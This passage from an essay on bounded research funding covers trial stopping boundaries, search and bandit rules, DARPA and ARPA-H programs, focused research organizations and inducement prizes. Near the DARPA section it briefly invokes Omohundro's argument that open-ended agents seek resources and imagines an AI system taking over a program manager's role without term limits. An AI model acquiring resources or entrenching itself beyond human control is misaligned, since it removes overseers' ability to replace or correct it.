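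In 1979, O'Brien and Fleming proposed a different boundary that is very hard to cross early and gets easier as the data build up. The table gives the level a result must reach at each of five equally spaced looks at the data to keep the overall false-positive rate at 5%.

| Look | Pocock | O'Brien–Fleming |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.58% | 0.0005% |
| 2 | 1.58% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 1.58% | 0.8% |
| 4 | 1.58% | 2.3% |
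| 5 | 1.58% | 4.1% |

Pocock's boundary can end a trial sooner if a treatment is much better. O'Brien and Fleming's requires overwhelming evidence while there are few patients, but makes the final test almost as easy to pass as if nobody had looked at the data earlier. It also needs only a slightly larger sample. In an example in *Approaches to analyzing binary data for large-scale A/B testing*, adding one early look raised the maximum size of each group from 500 to between 502 and 519. *Discrete sequential boundaries for clinical trials* (Lan and DeMets, 1983) later removed the need to fix the number of looks beforehand, by setting how fast a trial may use up its 5% allowance for false positives as the data come in.

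The choice of stopping boundary can determine whether a trial continues. *Adaptive designs in randomized clinical trials* reanalyzed a trial in multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, under several designs that also allowed stopping when a treatment looked unlikely to succeed. The Pocock version would have stopped the trial at the second look for that reason, while the O'Brien–Fleming version would have continued. Neither is simply the right choice, because they balance the interests of the patients in the trial against the strength of the final evidence differently.

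### Many projects at once

A funder who backs many cheap projects can expect most of them to fail and still do well. Ten independent projects that each have a 10% chance of success give a 65% chance of at least one success. But projects in the same field often depend on the same idea. Suppose that idea has a 50% chance of being right. Each project has an independent 20% chance of success if it is right, and they all fail if it is wrong. Each project still has a 10% chance overall, but the chance of at least one success falls to 45%.

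Shared risk also changes when to stop. Suppose a success is worth 20, one is enough, and each project costs 1. If the projects are independent, the next one is always worth trying. If they share an idea, each failure is evidence against that idea. After five failures, the next project's chance of success has fallen to 4.9%, so its expected return is slightly less than its cost and the funder should stop. Weitzman noted that correlation could also be a reason to try a project early, because its result gives information about the others, but he doubted that any simple rule could capture this.

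A funder can also pay for a project in stages. Economists call the right to continue, expand or abandon it later a "real option", by analogy with a financial option to buy a share at a set price. The foundation loses 10 on its program if it has to commit at the start, but gains 8.8, less the cost of the pilot, if it can wait for the pilot's result. More uncertainty can make such an option more valuable, because the funder benefits if the project goes very well and can abandon it if it goes badly.

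Other projects produce some return in every period, and the funder learns more about them as they run. Gittins and Jones solved a version of this problem, known as the multi-armed bandit after a row of slot machines. Each project gets an index, which is the steady payment at which the funder would be equally happy to take the payment from now on or to try the project first and keep the right to switch to the payment later. The best policy is to always work on the project with the highest index.

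For example, suppose a new method will yield either 1 every year or nothing, with equal chances, and one year's trial will show which. Each year's yield counts for 90% as much as the previous year's, so a certain yield of g a year forever is worth 10g. Trying the new method first is worth 5 for the chance that it works, plus 4.5g for the chance that it fails and the funder switches to the certain yield in the second year. The two options are equally good when 10g = 5 + 4.5g, which gives the new method an index of about 0.91. The funder should therefore try it before an established method that reliably yields 0.9, even though the new one yields only 0.5 a year on average. Choosing the project with the highest index is optimal only if the funder works on one project at a time and the idle projects stay as they were. Idle projects rarely stay unchanged when rival laboratories are working on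 them.

Pandora also keeps only one prize, but science can use many results at once. *A more general Pandora's rule?* (2015) studies when a similar rule is still optimal if the other prizes count too. In the simplest case, where the values add up, the funder should pay for every project that is worth more than it costs, even after others have succeeded.

### Why failing projects keep their money

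People who run research often find it hard to end a failing project. Applied Clinical Trials' *When is it Time to Kill Your Drug?* (2018) describes drugmakers that hold on to a drug even when all the signs are against it. According to The Medicine Maker, companies sometimes apply to begin testing a drug in people despite unpromising data. In *Why is it hard to terminate failing projects in pharmaceutical R&D?* (2015), Peck, Lendrem and colleagues asked how companies could overcome the barriers to ending projects earlier. These are mostly the views of people in the industry, so they show that the problem is familiar but not how common it is.

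Part of the explanation may be that the people closest to a project judge it by its own goals. Simon describes an experiment in which executives read the same business case and named the company's main problem. Sales and accounting executives tended to name sales, while manufacturing executives tended to name internal organization. A project team may likewise blame a disappointing result on the dose or the choice of patients, sometimes correctly. Team members could also lose their jobs if the project ends, and past spending can feel like a reason to continue even though it is not part of any of these rules.

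*Torching the Haystack* (2013) models drug development and predicts that ending weak projects early would cut research costs and time to market. These savings depend on how accurate the early tests are. The foundation's pilots, for example, screened out most of the wrong ideas but also a quarter of the right ones.

### When the rule says never to stop

All these calculations depend on the value of success, and a private funder may count only part of that value. Suppose a company can capture only 30% of the benefit of project A, because others can freely use what it learns. A success is then worth 3 to the company. Its expected return is 0.9 on a cost of 1, so it never starts the project, even though the expected net benefit to society is 2. This is a standard argument for publicly funding basic research.

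The calculations also require odds that researchers may not know, though they can sometimes learn them as they search. In *Learning While Searching for the Best Alternative*, Adam (1999) proved that reservation values still give the best strategy for many searchers who learn this way. But Kalayci and colleagues point out that no single stopping rule can stay within a fixed distance of the best one for every possible distribution of payoffs, so whoever chooses the rule has to assume something about results that nobody has seen yet.

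Rare, very large results matter most, particularly if AI makes each attempt much cheaper. The next table applies the threshold formula to three kinds of payoff. In the first, results are spread evenly between 0 and 1. In the second, results have no upper limit, but large ones are very rare (an exponential distribution with a mean of 1). In the third, large results are less rare, and the chance of getting more than x is 1/x² for any x above 1.

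| Payoffs | Cost per attempt | Stop at | Average attempts | Average total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even, 0 to 1 | 0.01 | 0.86 | 7 | 0.07 |
| Even, 0 to 1 | 0.0001 | 0.986 | 71 | 0.007 |
| Exponential | 0.01 | 4.6 | 100 | 1 |
| Exponential | 0.0001 | 9.2 | 10,000 | 1 |
| 1/x² | 0.01 | 100 | 10,000 | 100 |
| 1/x² | 0.0001 | 10,000 | 100 million | 10,000 |

Cheaper attempts always lead to more attempts, but total spending falls in the first case, stays the same in the second and rises a hundredfold in the third. So a field with rare, enormous successes could absorb more and more resources as research gets cheaper, even if its funders follow the best possible rule. Such a field would also be hard to recognize, because the third source has an 82% chance of producing nothing above 10 in 20 attempts and might be mistaken for the second.

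A payoff with no ceiling is therefore no reason in itself to search forever. In the third case the variance is infinite, but *House-Hunting Without Second Moments* (Ferguson and Klass, 2010) proves that the threshold rule is still optimal if the usual definition of an average is extended. The rule fails if the average payoff itself is infinite, as it is when the chance of getting more than x is 1/x. Another attempt is then worth more than any finite cost, whatever the searcher already has. Real payoffs have some limit, but if it is very high, the rule can still require a very long search. If the payoffs in this example are capped at a million and an attempt costs 0.01, the rule is to hold out for about 990,000, which takes nearly a million attempts on average.

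When attempts use no resources, the problem is different because there may be no best point at which to stop. Imagine a machine that can collect a prize of 1 − 1/n after n steps and gets nothing if it never collects. Taking one more step always raises the prize, but a machine that always takes one more step gets nothing. Someone therefore has to choose a stopping point that is good enough. This is Simon's satisficing, but here it would be necessary even with unlimited brainpower.

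Continuing indefinitely also makes sense in some ordinary cases. Cancer research keeps producing new projects, and their results add up instead of replacing one another. A funder has no reason to stop funding the field as long as some of those projects are worth more than they cost. Spending in any one year is still limited, because the funder rejects every project that would cost more than it is worth.

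## Programs and organizations that are built to end

A funder with an open-ended mission can still set an end date for each of its projects. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) has worked roughly this way since 1958. Its mission is to create technological surprises and to prevent other countries from surprising the United States with their own, which has no end point. But DARPA's *Structured for innovation* describes a portfolio made up largely of fixed-term programs. Other agencies and some nonprofits have copied this approach.

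### How DARPA sets up a program

A program usually starts with a program manager, a scientist or engineer whom DARPA hires for a few years. The manager designs the program, picks the teams, follows their work closely and decides whether to recommend more funding. Because the job is temporary, the manager has little time to accumulate power and a good reason to get something finished.

George Heilmeier, who directed DARPA from 1975 to 1977, wrote eight questions to help decide which risks were worth taking, and every program has to answer them. DARPA's *Heilmeier Catechism* lists them in full. The table applies them to expMath, a current program on AI for mathematics. Most of the answers come from DARPA's call for proposals, *Exponentiating Mathematics (expMath)* (2025). The cost comes from HigherGov's record of one team's contract, *HR001126CE054*.

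| Heilmeier's question, in short | Answer for expMath |
|---|---|
| The aim, without jargon | An AI collaborator that speeds up mathematics by orders of magnitude |
| Current practice and its limits | Mathematicians break problems into smaller statements, called lemmas, by hand, and proving each lemma is slow |
| What is new | AI that finds the lemmas and translates between ordinary language and a proof language such as Lean |
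| Who would care | People who work on factoring large numbers, climate models, quantum computing or computer security |
| The risks | Each team has to identify its own and plan for them |
| The cost | Up to $5.05 million for the team at the University of California, Los Angeles |
| The time | 36 months, with January 2026 as the planned start |
| The midterm and final exams | Tests every six months, with a goal of 90% of problems at 100 times the speed of a graduate student working by hand |

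The answers on cost, time and exams set three of the four limits of a bounded task. The fourth limit is on the means a team may use. None of the questions covers it directly, so the law and the contract have to set it.

DARPA pays separate teams to design the tests for expMath. They might remove a lemma from a published paper and see whether an AI system can supply the missing statement, prove it and explain the proof in ordinary language. An organization may bid on both building and testing systems, but it can't win both jobs, so no organization tests its own system. The testers also need a plan for finding lemmas that weren't in the systems' training data.

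### Living Foundries, from the call to the handover

DARPA launched Living Foundries in 2010 to make valuable molecules by reprogramming the metabolism of living cells. Many of these molecules were impossible or too expensive to make by ordinary chemistry. The main target was 1,000 molecules, which gave one of the program's two parts its name, 1000 Molecules. DARPA called for proposals for that part in 2013, and an award notice followed in February 2015 (SAM Daily, *Living Foundries*, 2015). By that October, six organizations were working on the program (Military & Aerospace Electronics, *DARPA works with six organizations on biological materials for military applications*, 2015).

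The Massachusetts Institute of Technology's contract had an option for a second phase. When DARPA exercised it, the contract grew by up to $8.1 million over 18 months, to a total of $19.3 million, according to ExecutiveBiz's *MIT Lands DARPA Contract Option for Engineering Biology Program's 1K Molecules Component*. DARPA had therefore committed about $11.2 million at first and could have kept the remaining 42% of the total by declining the option. Economists call this kind of go/no-go decision a real option.

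By December 2021 the teams had made more than 1,630 molecules and materials (DARPA, 2021). The count is only a proxy for useful results, because a team can make a molecule that nobody needs. DARPA had dealt with part of this problem in 2019, when it widened the program's objectives and began working with military laboratories to test molecules for particular uses. It then handed some of the technologies to five Army, Navy and Air Force research teams. For example, an Air Force team had made goggles that protect the eyes from lasers, and an Army team had made adhesives that might hold armor on vehicles. All five teams still had testing or development to do.

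So the program met its target well before anyone knew how much the molecules were worth. It also lasted 11 years, a long time for a fixed-term program, and outlasted its early managers. Alicia Jackson was a contact for the 2015 award, and Anne Cheever was in charge at the end.

### An exam that nobody scheduled

Teams in DARPA's Pandemic Prevention Platform (P3) had the harder target of getting from a sample of a new virus to a treatment within 60 days. The treatment had to protect patients within three days of a dose. DARPA set a deadline of May 1, 2017 for proposals (DARPA, 2017). By February 2018 it had contracts with Duke University, Vanderbilt University and two companies, MedImmune and AbCellera (DARPA, 2018). Duke's award was $12.8 million over 30 months, according to Infection Control Today's *Duke Institute Tapped to Build a Rapid-Response System for Viral Pandemics*. ExecutiveGov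 reported that DARPA planned four years of work and five simulated outbreaks, and would choose some of the viruses. Each team also had to show in a small human trial that its product was safe.

With four teams, DARPA was protected against one team's mistakes but less protected against a mistake in the program's central idea. All the teams were supposed to find protective antibodies and give patients DNA or RNA instructions for making them. If that way of delivering antibodies had failed in people, it could have failed for all four teams at once, like the projects in the last section that all depended on one idea.

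AbCellera's DARPA-supported technology was ready in January 2020, when COVID-19 arrived, according to *Saving millions of lives but some resources squandered*, a review of health research during the pandemic. In February, a recovered patient's blood reached a US government laboratory, and the company worked with government scientists and the drugmaker Eli Lilly to find an antibody in it, bamlanivimab. The first trial began on May 28, and the FDA authorized emergency use on November 9, according to *Monoclonal antibodies for COVID-19 therapy and SARS-CoV-2 detection*. *Healthcare Innovations to Address the Challenges of the COVID-19 Pandemic* reports that 1.6% of treated patients in a later-stage trial went to the hospital, compared with 6% of untreated patients. The FDA withdrew the authorization in April 2021, after resistant variants spread, and later allowed the antibody in combination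 with another.

By P3's standards, the result was mixed. Even the first trial patients got the drug about three to four months after the blood sample was taken, well over the 60-day target. Lilly also manufactured the antibody and gave it by infusion instead of using the genetic delivery DARPA had wanted. Yet bamlanivimab was the first antibody against the virus to be available outside trials, and patients benefited from it. A manager who applied the 60-day target strictly might have cut off AbCellera just before its work became useful. It is hard to know how much credit DARPA deserves, since government scientists and Lilly did much of the work and AbCellera might have found other funding.

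### When events overtake the target

A fixed number can also go out of date. DARPA asked for expMath's tests to cover three fields and identified each by a famous problem: the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, the Riemann hypothesis, and P versus NP, which asks whether every problem with quickly checkable answers can also be solved quickly. The Los Angeles team got its contract in March 2026. By the end of November, when the program still had about two years to run, *Shaping the Future of Mathematics with AI* (Brune and van Erven, 2026) listed Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis among the problems that people had resolved with substantial help from AI.

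These results suggest that a goal that looked radical in spring 2025 may be ordinary by the time expMath ends. They don't mean that anyone has passed the program's exams, which test whether a system can supply missing lemmas, not whether it can solve famous problems. The exams also may not measure understanding, which DARPA's call ranks above technical correctness as a driver of mathematical progress. A system could supply 90% of the missing lemmas without giving anyone much new understanding.

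DARPA is trying another approach in MATHBAC, a program on the mathematics of how AI agents communicate. DARPA's *Mathematics of Boosting Agentic Communication (MATHBAC)* (2026) sets out about 34 months of work in two phases. In its answers to bidders' questions, DARPA (2026) refers to a "living metric", which evaluators will base on the best existing AI system for scientific discovery. That should keep the test from becoming too easy. But the standard will rise whenever someone elsewhere builds a better system, so a team can't know in advance how well it must do. That leaves mainly the budget and the end date to keep the task bounded.

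### ARPA-H and the one-hour heart

Congress created the Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H) in March 2022 to apply DARPA's methods to medicine. It began as an independent entity within NIH, according to *Biomedical Research Funding* (2025), a statement from the immunologists' association AAI. Its director is Alicia Jackson, who worked on Living Foundries. The director now reports directly to the health secretary, according to the Science, Technology and Innovation Board's *Alicia Jackson* (2026).

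ARPA-H's managers serve for three to six years, choose the teams and make the go/no-go decisions, according to its *Congressional Justification for Appropriations Committees* (2026). One of the agency's projects, HEART, is meant to print a working human heart in under an hour. Stanford University won the contract, worth up to $26.3 million, in 2023 and planned to implant a printed heart in a pig within five years. So far the team has printed a full-sized heart structure, including its network of blood vessels, in four hours.

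Speed matters because living cells can deteriorate during a long print. But a heart-shaped object printed in 50 minutes would meet the time limit even if it couldn't pump blood. The requirement that the heart be functional is therefore more important than the time limit, and much harder to test.

Jackson writes in the same budget request that ARPA-H quickly ends projects that miss their milestones, but the document gives no examples. The Trump administration cancelled HEROES, an ARPA-H program to improve preventive care, in 2025 as part of an effort to cut the agency's budget, according to FABBS's *New Leadership of ARPA-H and ONR* (2025). The fact that a program ended early therefore doesn't prove that anyone evaluated its results.

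ARPA-H has missed some of its own targets. It wanted 50 program managers in fiscal year 2025 and had 27. It also planned to commit 60% of its money within a year of receiving it and committed 6.9%. The shortage of managers is more worrying for this way of working, because an agency that makes its managers leave has to keep finding good replacements.

### Organizations with a fixed life

DARPA and ARPA-H mostly pay existing universities and companies, but some useful work suits neither kind of institution. A university may not reward researchers for years of maintaining software, and a company can't easily make money from a tool it gives away. In *Unblock research bottlenecks with non-profit start-ups* (2022), Marblestone, Gamick, Kalil and colleagues argued for a different kind of institution, the focused research organization. This is a small nonprofit with a full-time team, a life of about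 five years, and one defined product that other researchers can use, such as a dataset or an instrument. Marblestone and Gamick founded Convergent Research, a nonprofit that sets up such organizations. One of them, E11 Bio, develops tools for mapping the wiring of the brain.

Another develops Lean, the language in which Alpöge and Claude wrote their proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Leonardo de Moura, who had started Lean at Microsoft about a decade earlier, launched the Lean organization with Sebastian Ullrich in 2023. They gave it five years to make Lean faster, easier to use and better at filling in routine steps of proofs.

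Lean's five-year term ends in 2028, but mathematicians will still need someone to fix bugs and keep old proofs working with new versions. The founders anticipated this and planned for Lean to support itself by then. A dataset can remain useful for years after the team that published it closes down, but software that many people depend on needs a permanent home in a foundation, a university or a company.

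The US National Science Foundation (NSF) has since adopted a similar idea on a larger scale. In late 2025, NSF announced Tech Labs, a plan to fund independent research organizations to tackle technical bottlenecks. The American Institute of Physics reported that NSF expected to choose teams in the first half of 2026. That plan seems to have become X-Labs, a $1.5 billion investment that NSF began in May 2026. In September, NSF added three topics, including AI for physical systems. The Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling Team Science is the Important Experiment We Need* presents X-Labs as an attempt to build on the success of focused research organizations.

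Caleb Watney of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, had used the same name in August 2025 for a proposal to fund 25 labs at $10 million to $50 million a year each for seven years. One such lab would cost $70 million to $350 million, so NSF's $1.5 billion would pay for four to 21 of them. AIP linked Watney's proposal to flexible block grants, and some of the work he had in mind was exploratory. NSF is instead paying by milestones, which will be easier for teams that already know their next steps.

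### What studies of the model have found

DARPA's reputation owes a lot to a few famous successes, such as the ARPANET, a forerunner of the internet, and the Grand Challenge races for driverless cars. A list of successes is poor evidence for DARPA's model because it leaves out the programs that failed and can't show what other funders would have achieved with the same money.

In *Funding Breakthrough Research* (2019), Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues emphasized the agency's administrative flexibility and its program directors' authority to design programs, select projects and manage them actively. They argued that the model suits research that serves a mission, in young technologies that existing institutions are not developing well. This excludes a lot of science, such as a biologist's study of ants out of curiosity, or work on a mature technology that companies are already improving.

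The best comparisons come from ARPA-E, the US Department of Energy's version of DARPA. *Patenting and business outcomes for cleantech startups funded by the Advanced Research Projects Agency-Energy* (Goldstein, Doblinger and colleagues, 2020) followed 25 startups that won funding in 2010. They did better at patenting than both rejected applicants and other clean-energy startups. They also did better as businesses than the rejected applicants, but not significantly better than the other startups.

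ARPA-E may have picked companies that would have patented more anyway, and 25 is a small sample. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if technical milestones mainly produce technical progress. Patents are a proxy for cleaner energy, just as molecule counts are a proxy for useful materials.

In *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds*, Goldstein and Kearney also found that ARPA-E's directors liked proposals on which the reviewers disagreed, especially when at least one reviewer was enthusiastic. A panel that went by average scores would have turned some of these down. Weitzman's rule gives a reason to favor such long shots, as long as the funder can move on when they fail.

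But the directors did not treat milestones as automatic stopping rules. In *Know when to fold 'em* (2020), Goldstein and Kearney used the agency's internal records to show how directors changed milestones, schedules and budgets while projects were running, and ended some projects early. Changing a milestone is sensible when a team learns that it was the wrong one, but it also lets a director attached to a failing project easily keep it going. Drug trials guard against that by fixing the stopping rule in advance. But a trial is designed to answer one narrow question, while a young technology can change so much in two years that the original question no longer makes sense.

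Some research has no good milestones because nobody can describe what progress should look like in a year's time. The decades of work on RAS are a likely example. A five-year program midway through that work could have set a target for the number of compounds found that bind to the protein, and its teams might have either met the target with useless compounds or missed it and lost their funding. Ordinary grants were probably a better fit, because scientists could renew them based on what they had learned.

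### The agency stays

DARPA's programs end, but the agency keeps starting new ones, which often continue earlier work. P3's way of delivering antibodies came from an earlier program, ADEPT, according to DARPA's *P3*. The call for MATHBAC came out about three months after expMath's planned start. Drexler could cite these programs, along with RAS research, as bounded projects that add up to a long pursuit, although people such as Jackson also carry the aim from job to job.

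An agency whose aim never ends has some of the same reasons to seek resources as the agents in Omohundro's argument. Robles (2026) reported in *Baldwin* that a new advocacy group is already seeking a bigger budget for ARPA-H. But ARPA-H can't set its own budget. The White House makes a request each year and Congress decides.

| Fiscal year | White House request for ARPA-H | Amount from Congress |
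|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $6.5 billion | $1 billion |
| 2023 | $5 billion | $1.5 billion |
| 2024 | $2.5 billion | $1.5 billion |
| 2025 | $1.5 billion | $1.5 billion |
| 2026 | $945 million | $1.5 billion |
| 2027 | $945 million | Not settled by November 2026 |

Congress refused most of the money in the White House's first request for ARPA-H, but later gave the agency more than the White House wanted. The request for 2027 would cut the agency's budget by 37%, and Senator Tammy Baldwin has called it "dead on arrival".

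DARPA and ARPA-H can pursue open-ended aims while other people control their budgets, their managers leave after a few years, and, in a program like expMath, outside teams grade the results. An AI system could work inside such a program as one of the teams without having any say over the next program. If it also took over the program manager's job, it would choose new projects and decide which old ones to continue, and it wouldn't have to leave after a few years unless someone deliberately replaced it.

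## Prizes and contests with a fixed target

DARPA usually picks its teams and pays them while they work. A sponsor can instead announce a target result, a test for it and a reward, and pay only whoever succeeds. Entrants choose their own methods and mostly cover their own costs. Economists call this an inducement prize, to distinguish it from awards like the Nobel Prize, which honor work already done. Challenge Works (2026), an organization that designs such prizes, argues that they attract unusual competitors because the sponsor sets a goal without prescribing a method.

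### What a sponsor has to decide

A sponsor can pay the first entrant to reach a target, but then the contest may never end. Paying the best entrant by a set date avoids this but may reward a poor result. The sponsor also has to choose the judges and decide whether the winner must share the method. The sponsors of six schemes settled these questions differently.

| Scheme | Who gets paid | Reward | Who judges | What happens to the method |
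|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longitude rewards (1714), for locating ships | Anyone whose method passes a sea trial | Up to £20,000 | Government commissioners | The main winner had to reveal his design |
| DARPA Grand Challenge (2005), for driverless vehicles | The fastest to finish within 10 hours | $2 million | DARPA | Teams keep it |
| Netflix Prize (2006), for predicting movie ratings | The most accurate team, 30 days after one passes the target | $1 million | Netflix engineers and outside experts | The winner publishes it and licenses it to Netflix |
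| CASP (since 1994), for predicting protein structures | Nobody | Recognition | Independent scientists | Teams describe it |
| Pneumococcal vaccine commitment (2009) | Every qualifying manufacturer, by the dose | $1.5 billion | An independent committee | Manufacturers keep it |
| XPRIZE Healthspan (2023), for healthier aging | The best team that passes, in 2030 | Up to $81 million | A judging panel | Trial data go to a shared center |

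A larger prize can attract too many entrants. Suppose that a success is worth 10 to society, each attempt costs 1 and has an independent 30% chance of success, and the sponsor picks the winner at random from those who succeed. The fourth attempt adds slightly more than 1 to the expected value and the fifth adds only 0.7, so four attempts are best. But a prize of 10 would attract nine entrants, because each one ignores how much it lowers the others' chances of winning. Nine attempts cost 9 and produce 9.6 on average, while four cost 4 and produce 7.6. A prize of 5.5 would attract four entrants.

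### Harrison's watch

Sailors in the early 18th century could find their latitude from the sun but had no reliable way to find their longitude. Works in Progress' *Why innovation prizes fail* recounts that about 2,000 people died in 1707 when a British fleet misjudged its position and hit rocks off the Isles of Scilly. In 1714, Parliament offered £10,000 for a method accurate to one degree, £15,000 for two-thirds of a degree and £20,000 for half a degree. Each method was to be tested on a voyage to the West Indies.

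The Earth turns half a degree in two minutes, so a clock keeping its home port's time would qualify for the top reward if it was off by less than two minutes after a voyage of about six weeks, or roughly three seconds a day. John Harrison spent decades building clocks for this purpose. His fourth timekeeper was off by about 39 seconds on its second official trial, which began in 1764.

The commissioners still withheld half of the £20,000. The law required a method that was "practicable and useful at sea", and they argued that one excellent watch didn't qualify until someone could make copies. After Harrison explained the design, they paid him £7,500, the first half less some earlier payments. He made one of the two further copies they wanted, then appealed to the king. Parliament gave him a final £8,750 in 1773, when he was 80, bringing his total to £23,065 over 36 years.

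Both sides had a point. Harrison had met the stated accuracy, but Parliament wanted safer ships, and a single watch could guide only one of them. Requiring copies from the start would have been fairer. Baker, Dunn and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Birth of the Board of Longitude* that the Board came into being only during this affair, so the institution for judging entries took shape after Harrison's watch had already succeeded.

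### A race across the desert

DARPA's first Grand Challenge, in March 2004, was easier to judge. It offered $1 million to the team whose vehicle drove itself fastest over a 142-mile course in the Mojave Desert within a time limit. Teams were not allowed to steer their vehicles remotely. None of the 15 vehicles that started finished the course, and the one that went farthest got stuck after about seven miles.

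DARPA repeated the race in October 2005 with a $2 million prize and a 132-mile course. Five of the 23 vehicles finished, four of them within the 10-hour limit, and Stanford University's car won in just under seven hours. All but one of the vehicles went farther than the best vehicle had the year before. A program manager with strict milestones might well have cut most of the teams after 2004, but DARPA could let them all continue because the teams were paying for their own work.

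A vehicle could pass DARPA's 2005 test completely and still be far from useful on a city street, because the desert course had no pedestrians or ordinary traffic. DARPA added traffic in a 2007 contest. The general public could first ride in cars with nobody at the wheel in 2020, in part of the Phoenix area.

### Netflix's 10 percent

Netflix, which then rented DVDs by mail, wanted to improve its movie recommendations. It measured their quality by the typical error in predicting how many stars out of five a customer would give a movie. Its own system had an error of 0.9525, and Netflix (2006) offered $1 million for reducing that to 0.8572 or less, a cut of 10%.

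Netflix gave entrants about 100 million ratings, and they had to predict another 2.8 million. Each team could submit predictions once a week. Netflix published the scores on part of the withheld ratings but judged the contest on the rest, so a team couldn't win just by adjusting its system to the public scores. Once a team passed the target, all teams had 30 days to submit better entries.

More than 40,000 teams took part in the Netflix Prize, according to Netflix (2009). Two alliances of former rivals had the same score to four decimal places, and the one that had submitted about 20 minutes earlier won. If the teams worked for an average of 25 hours each, Netflix got a million hours of work for $1 million.

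*Big & Personal* (Amatriain, 2013), an account from inside Netflix, calls the rating error a "proxy question" that was easier to measure than good recommendations. In the first year, the leading team cut the error by 8.43% with a blend of 107 algorithms and won a $50,000 progress prize. Netflix took the two best algorithms, which together cut the error by about 7.5%, and adapted them for everyday use. It never used the final winning blend of hundreds of models, because the extra accuracy didn't justify the engineering work. By then the company was also moving to streaming, where it could see what people watched.

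Within a year, Netflix had two algorithms that gave it roughly three-quarters of the improvement it wanted. The million-dollar prize was not necessarily wasted, since it may be why so many teams entered.

Netflix then announced a second contest with no accuracy target, in which the leading teams after six and 18 months would each win $500,000. Researchers had shown they could identify some customers in the supposedly anonymous data from the first contest, and Netflix cancelled the second in 2010 after a privacy lawsuit. A team's score measured only accuracy, so it couldn't reflect this harm to customers.

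### CASP and AlphaFold

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. Predicting the shape from the chain was a famous problem in biology for about 50 years. In 1994, scientists began CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction), a contest held every two years. The organizers collect proteins whose shapes laboratories have worked out but not yet published, or will soon work out. Teams receive the amino acid sequences and submit predictions, which independent assessors compare with the laboratory results.

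The main score runs from 0 to 100. The assessors lay the predicted shape over the measured one and find the percentage of amino acids within one, two, four and eight angstroms of their correct positions (an angstrom is a ten-billionth of a meter). The score is the average of the four percentages. Scientists regard a score of about 90 as comparable to a laboratory measurement.

In the decade up to 2016, the best teams typically scored about 40 or below on the hardest proteins. Google DeepMind's AI system AlphaFold scored nearly 60 on them in 2018. In 2020, a redesigned AlphaFold had a median score of 87 on the hardest proteins and 92.4 overall.

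CASP worked unusually well as a test. Every round uses new proteins, so a team can't tune its system to the answers, and the measure is close to what biologists want to know. CASP kept a consistent record through many years of slow progress, which made the jump in 2020 hard to dispute. But AlphaFold depended on a public archive of more than 100,000 structures that laboratories had measured over decades, mostly with grants and without any funding from CASP.

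The contest also continued after AlphaFold's success, with the organizers putting more weight on harder problems, such as groups of proteins that fit together. Predicting a protein's shape is a narrower problem than explaining how it works, since the shape doesn't show how the protein moves or which drug would safely change its behavior.

### Paying for vaccines by the dose

A contest prize may produce a vaccine that nobody manufactures for poor people. In an advance market commitment, donors instead promise to subsidize a future product, and manufacturers earn the subsidy by supplying it. Five governments and the Gates Foundation tried this with vaccines against pneumococcal disease, a major cause of pneumonia deaths among young children.

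The donors committed $1.5 billion and aimed for 200 million doses a year. A manufacturer that promised a share of those doses would receive the same share of the money. In 2010, GSK and Pfizer each promised 30 million doses a year for ten years, or 15% of the target, so each could earn $225 million from the fund. They could charge at most $3.50 a dose, and the fund added another $3.50 until a company's share ran out. The extra payment would cover about 64 million of a company's 300 million doses, bringing the average price to $4.25 a dose. Countries had to request the vaccine, so the companies had to make one that health ministries wanted.

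By 2020, more than 150 million children had received these vaccines. But GSK's and Pfizer's products were already at or near approval when the scheme began, so it mainly encouraged the companies to build factories and sell at a low price. A third manufacturer, the Serum Institute of India, joined in 2020 at a lower price. Rethink Priorities, a research organization, lists the scheme's failure to speed up research as one of the main criticisms, along with supply shortages and weak competition. The case is good evidence that donors can secure wide access to a vaccine this way, but weak evidence that they can get a new one invented.

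### Turning slower aging into a test

XPRIZE, a nonprofit that runs large contests, faces a harder problem with Healthspan, its $101 million prize for healthier aging. No drug is approved for aging itself, and there is no validated biological marker or accepted trial endpoint, according to the Reagan-Udall Foundation's *Affecting the Aging Trajectory* (2026), a summary of a meeting on how the FDA might evaluate such drugs. It would also take decades to see whether a treatment made people live longer.

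The contest therefore tests how well people function. Within a year, a treatment has to restore muscle, cognitive and immune function by at least 10 years, with a goal of 20. According to slides from the Reagan-Udall Foundation meeting, the judges will compare improvements with the decline expected over 10, 15 or 20 years in a reference population. For example, if a fitness measure averaged 27 at age 60 and 24 at age 70, a treatment that raised it by 3 within a year would restore about 10 years of that function. In an earlier version of the rules, XPRIZE set rewards of $61 million, $71 million and $81 million for the three levels.

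In August 2026, XPRIZE named 20 finalists, who will run trials through 2029 (*20 Healthspan Finalist Teams Advance in the Race to Extend Healthy Aging*). One team, from Mount Sinai in New York, told the Reagan-Udall Foundation meeting that it would combine exercise, a compound called spermidine, and rapamycin, a drug that dampens the immune system. It plans to measure how much oxygen people can use during hard exercise, how quickly they process information, and a threshold for immune function.

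Hard exercise can raise oxygen use within months, so a team could do well on that measure without slowing anyone's aging. Requiring teams to improve three kinds of function makes this less likely, but meeting that requirement wouldn't show that the gains will last or prevent disease. XPRIZE had to choose a test before the field had agreed on what to measure. At the meeting, David Allison of Baylor College of Medicine warned that combined measures are often poorly defined and called lifespan the most credible endpoint. John Beard of Columbia University replied, in effect, that death and serious disease come too late to be useful signals.

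When research is expensive, a prize tends to become partly a grant. XPRIZE gave 10 of the finalists $1 million each because trials cost so much. Any late entrant would have to run a trial with 100 to 200 people and pay its partners more than $2 million, with no guarantee of winning anything. Harrison also received advances, starting in 1737.

### Do prizes lead to more innovation?

A contest can reward an invention that would have appeared anyway. The best historical evidence that prizes lead to additional inventions comes from *Inducement prizes and innovation* (Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas, 2012), which studied awards from the Royal Agricultural Society of England between 1839 and 1939. The society often rotated its prize categories on a fixed schedule. If it had instead chosen fashionable technologies, inventions in those categories would have increased whether or not the prizes had any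 effect.

Brunt and colleagues found that prizes greatly increased the number of entries and the quality of patents at the time, particularly when prize categories followed a strict rotation. Medals were especially effective, so recognition may have mattered more than money. Inventors switching from other work explained only part of the increase. The prizes mostly rewarded improvements to farm machinery, which judges could inspect at a show, so the findings may have little bearing on a prize for a cure.

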